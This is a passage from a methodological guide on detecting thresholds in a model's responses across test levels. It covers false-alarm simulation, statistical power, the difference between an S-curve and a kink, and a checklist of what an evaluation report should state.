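If the actual false-alarm rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 repetitions will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the rate is too high, the evaluator can make the test stricter until it falls to 5%. For the kink, the evaluator should also calculate the intervals' coverage using only the runs that declare a threshold. Only those intervals would be published, and they may miss the true value more often.

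Another useful test case is a curve that is straight on the log-odds scale but flattens near zero on the probability scale. A rule that often finds a threshold in this curve can't distinguish a limit in the model's behaviour from the lower bound of the scale.

The S-curve and the kink differ by at most 0.05 at the six levels, which is about one standard error of a cell mean with 70 answers. If answers at different levels were independent, a lack-of-fit test would need roughly 1,000 items for an 80% chance of rejecting the two-line model when the S-curve is true (own arithmetic). A study with only 70 answers per cell might show that the response bends and roughly where, but it couldn't show whether the bend is abrupt. An evaluator who wants to study abruptness needs many more items or a narrower question, such as whether the response at level 3 is still close to its value at level 1.

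### What a report should state

- The definition of the threshold: a kink, a jump, the midpoint of a curve or a limit on acceptable risk.
- The levels, the number of items and answers at each one, and which items are missing at which levels.
- The mean and interval for every level, including sparse ones, on the original scale and on any transformed scale.
- Every model that the analyst fitted, including a straight line and a smooth curve, and how well each predicts items left out of the fit.
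- The slope on each side of the breakpoint, with intervals.
- The distribution of bootstrap breakpoints, the number of failed fits, and how the analysis treated them.
- How much the threshold varies between items and between wordings.
- The decision rule, the date on which the evaluators fixed it, and any later changes.
- The false-alarm rate, power and coverage from the simulation, with the code and the trial-level data.
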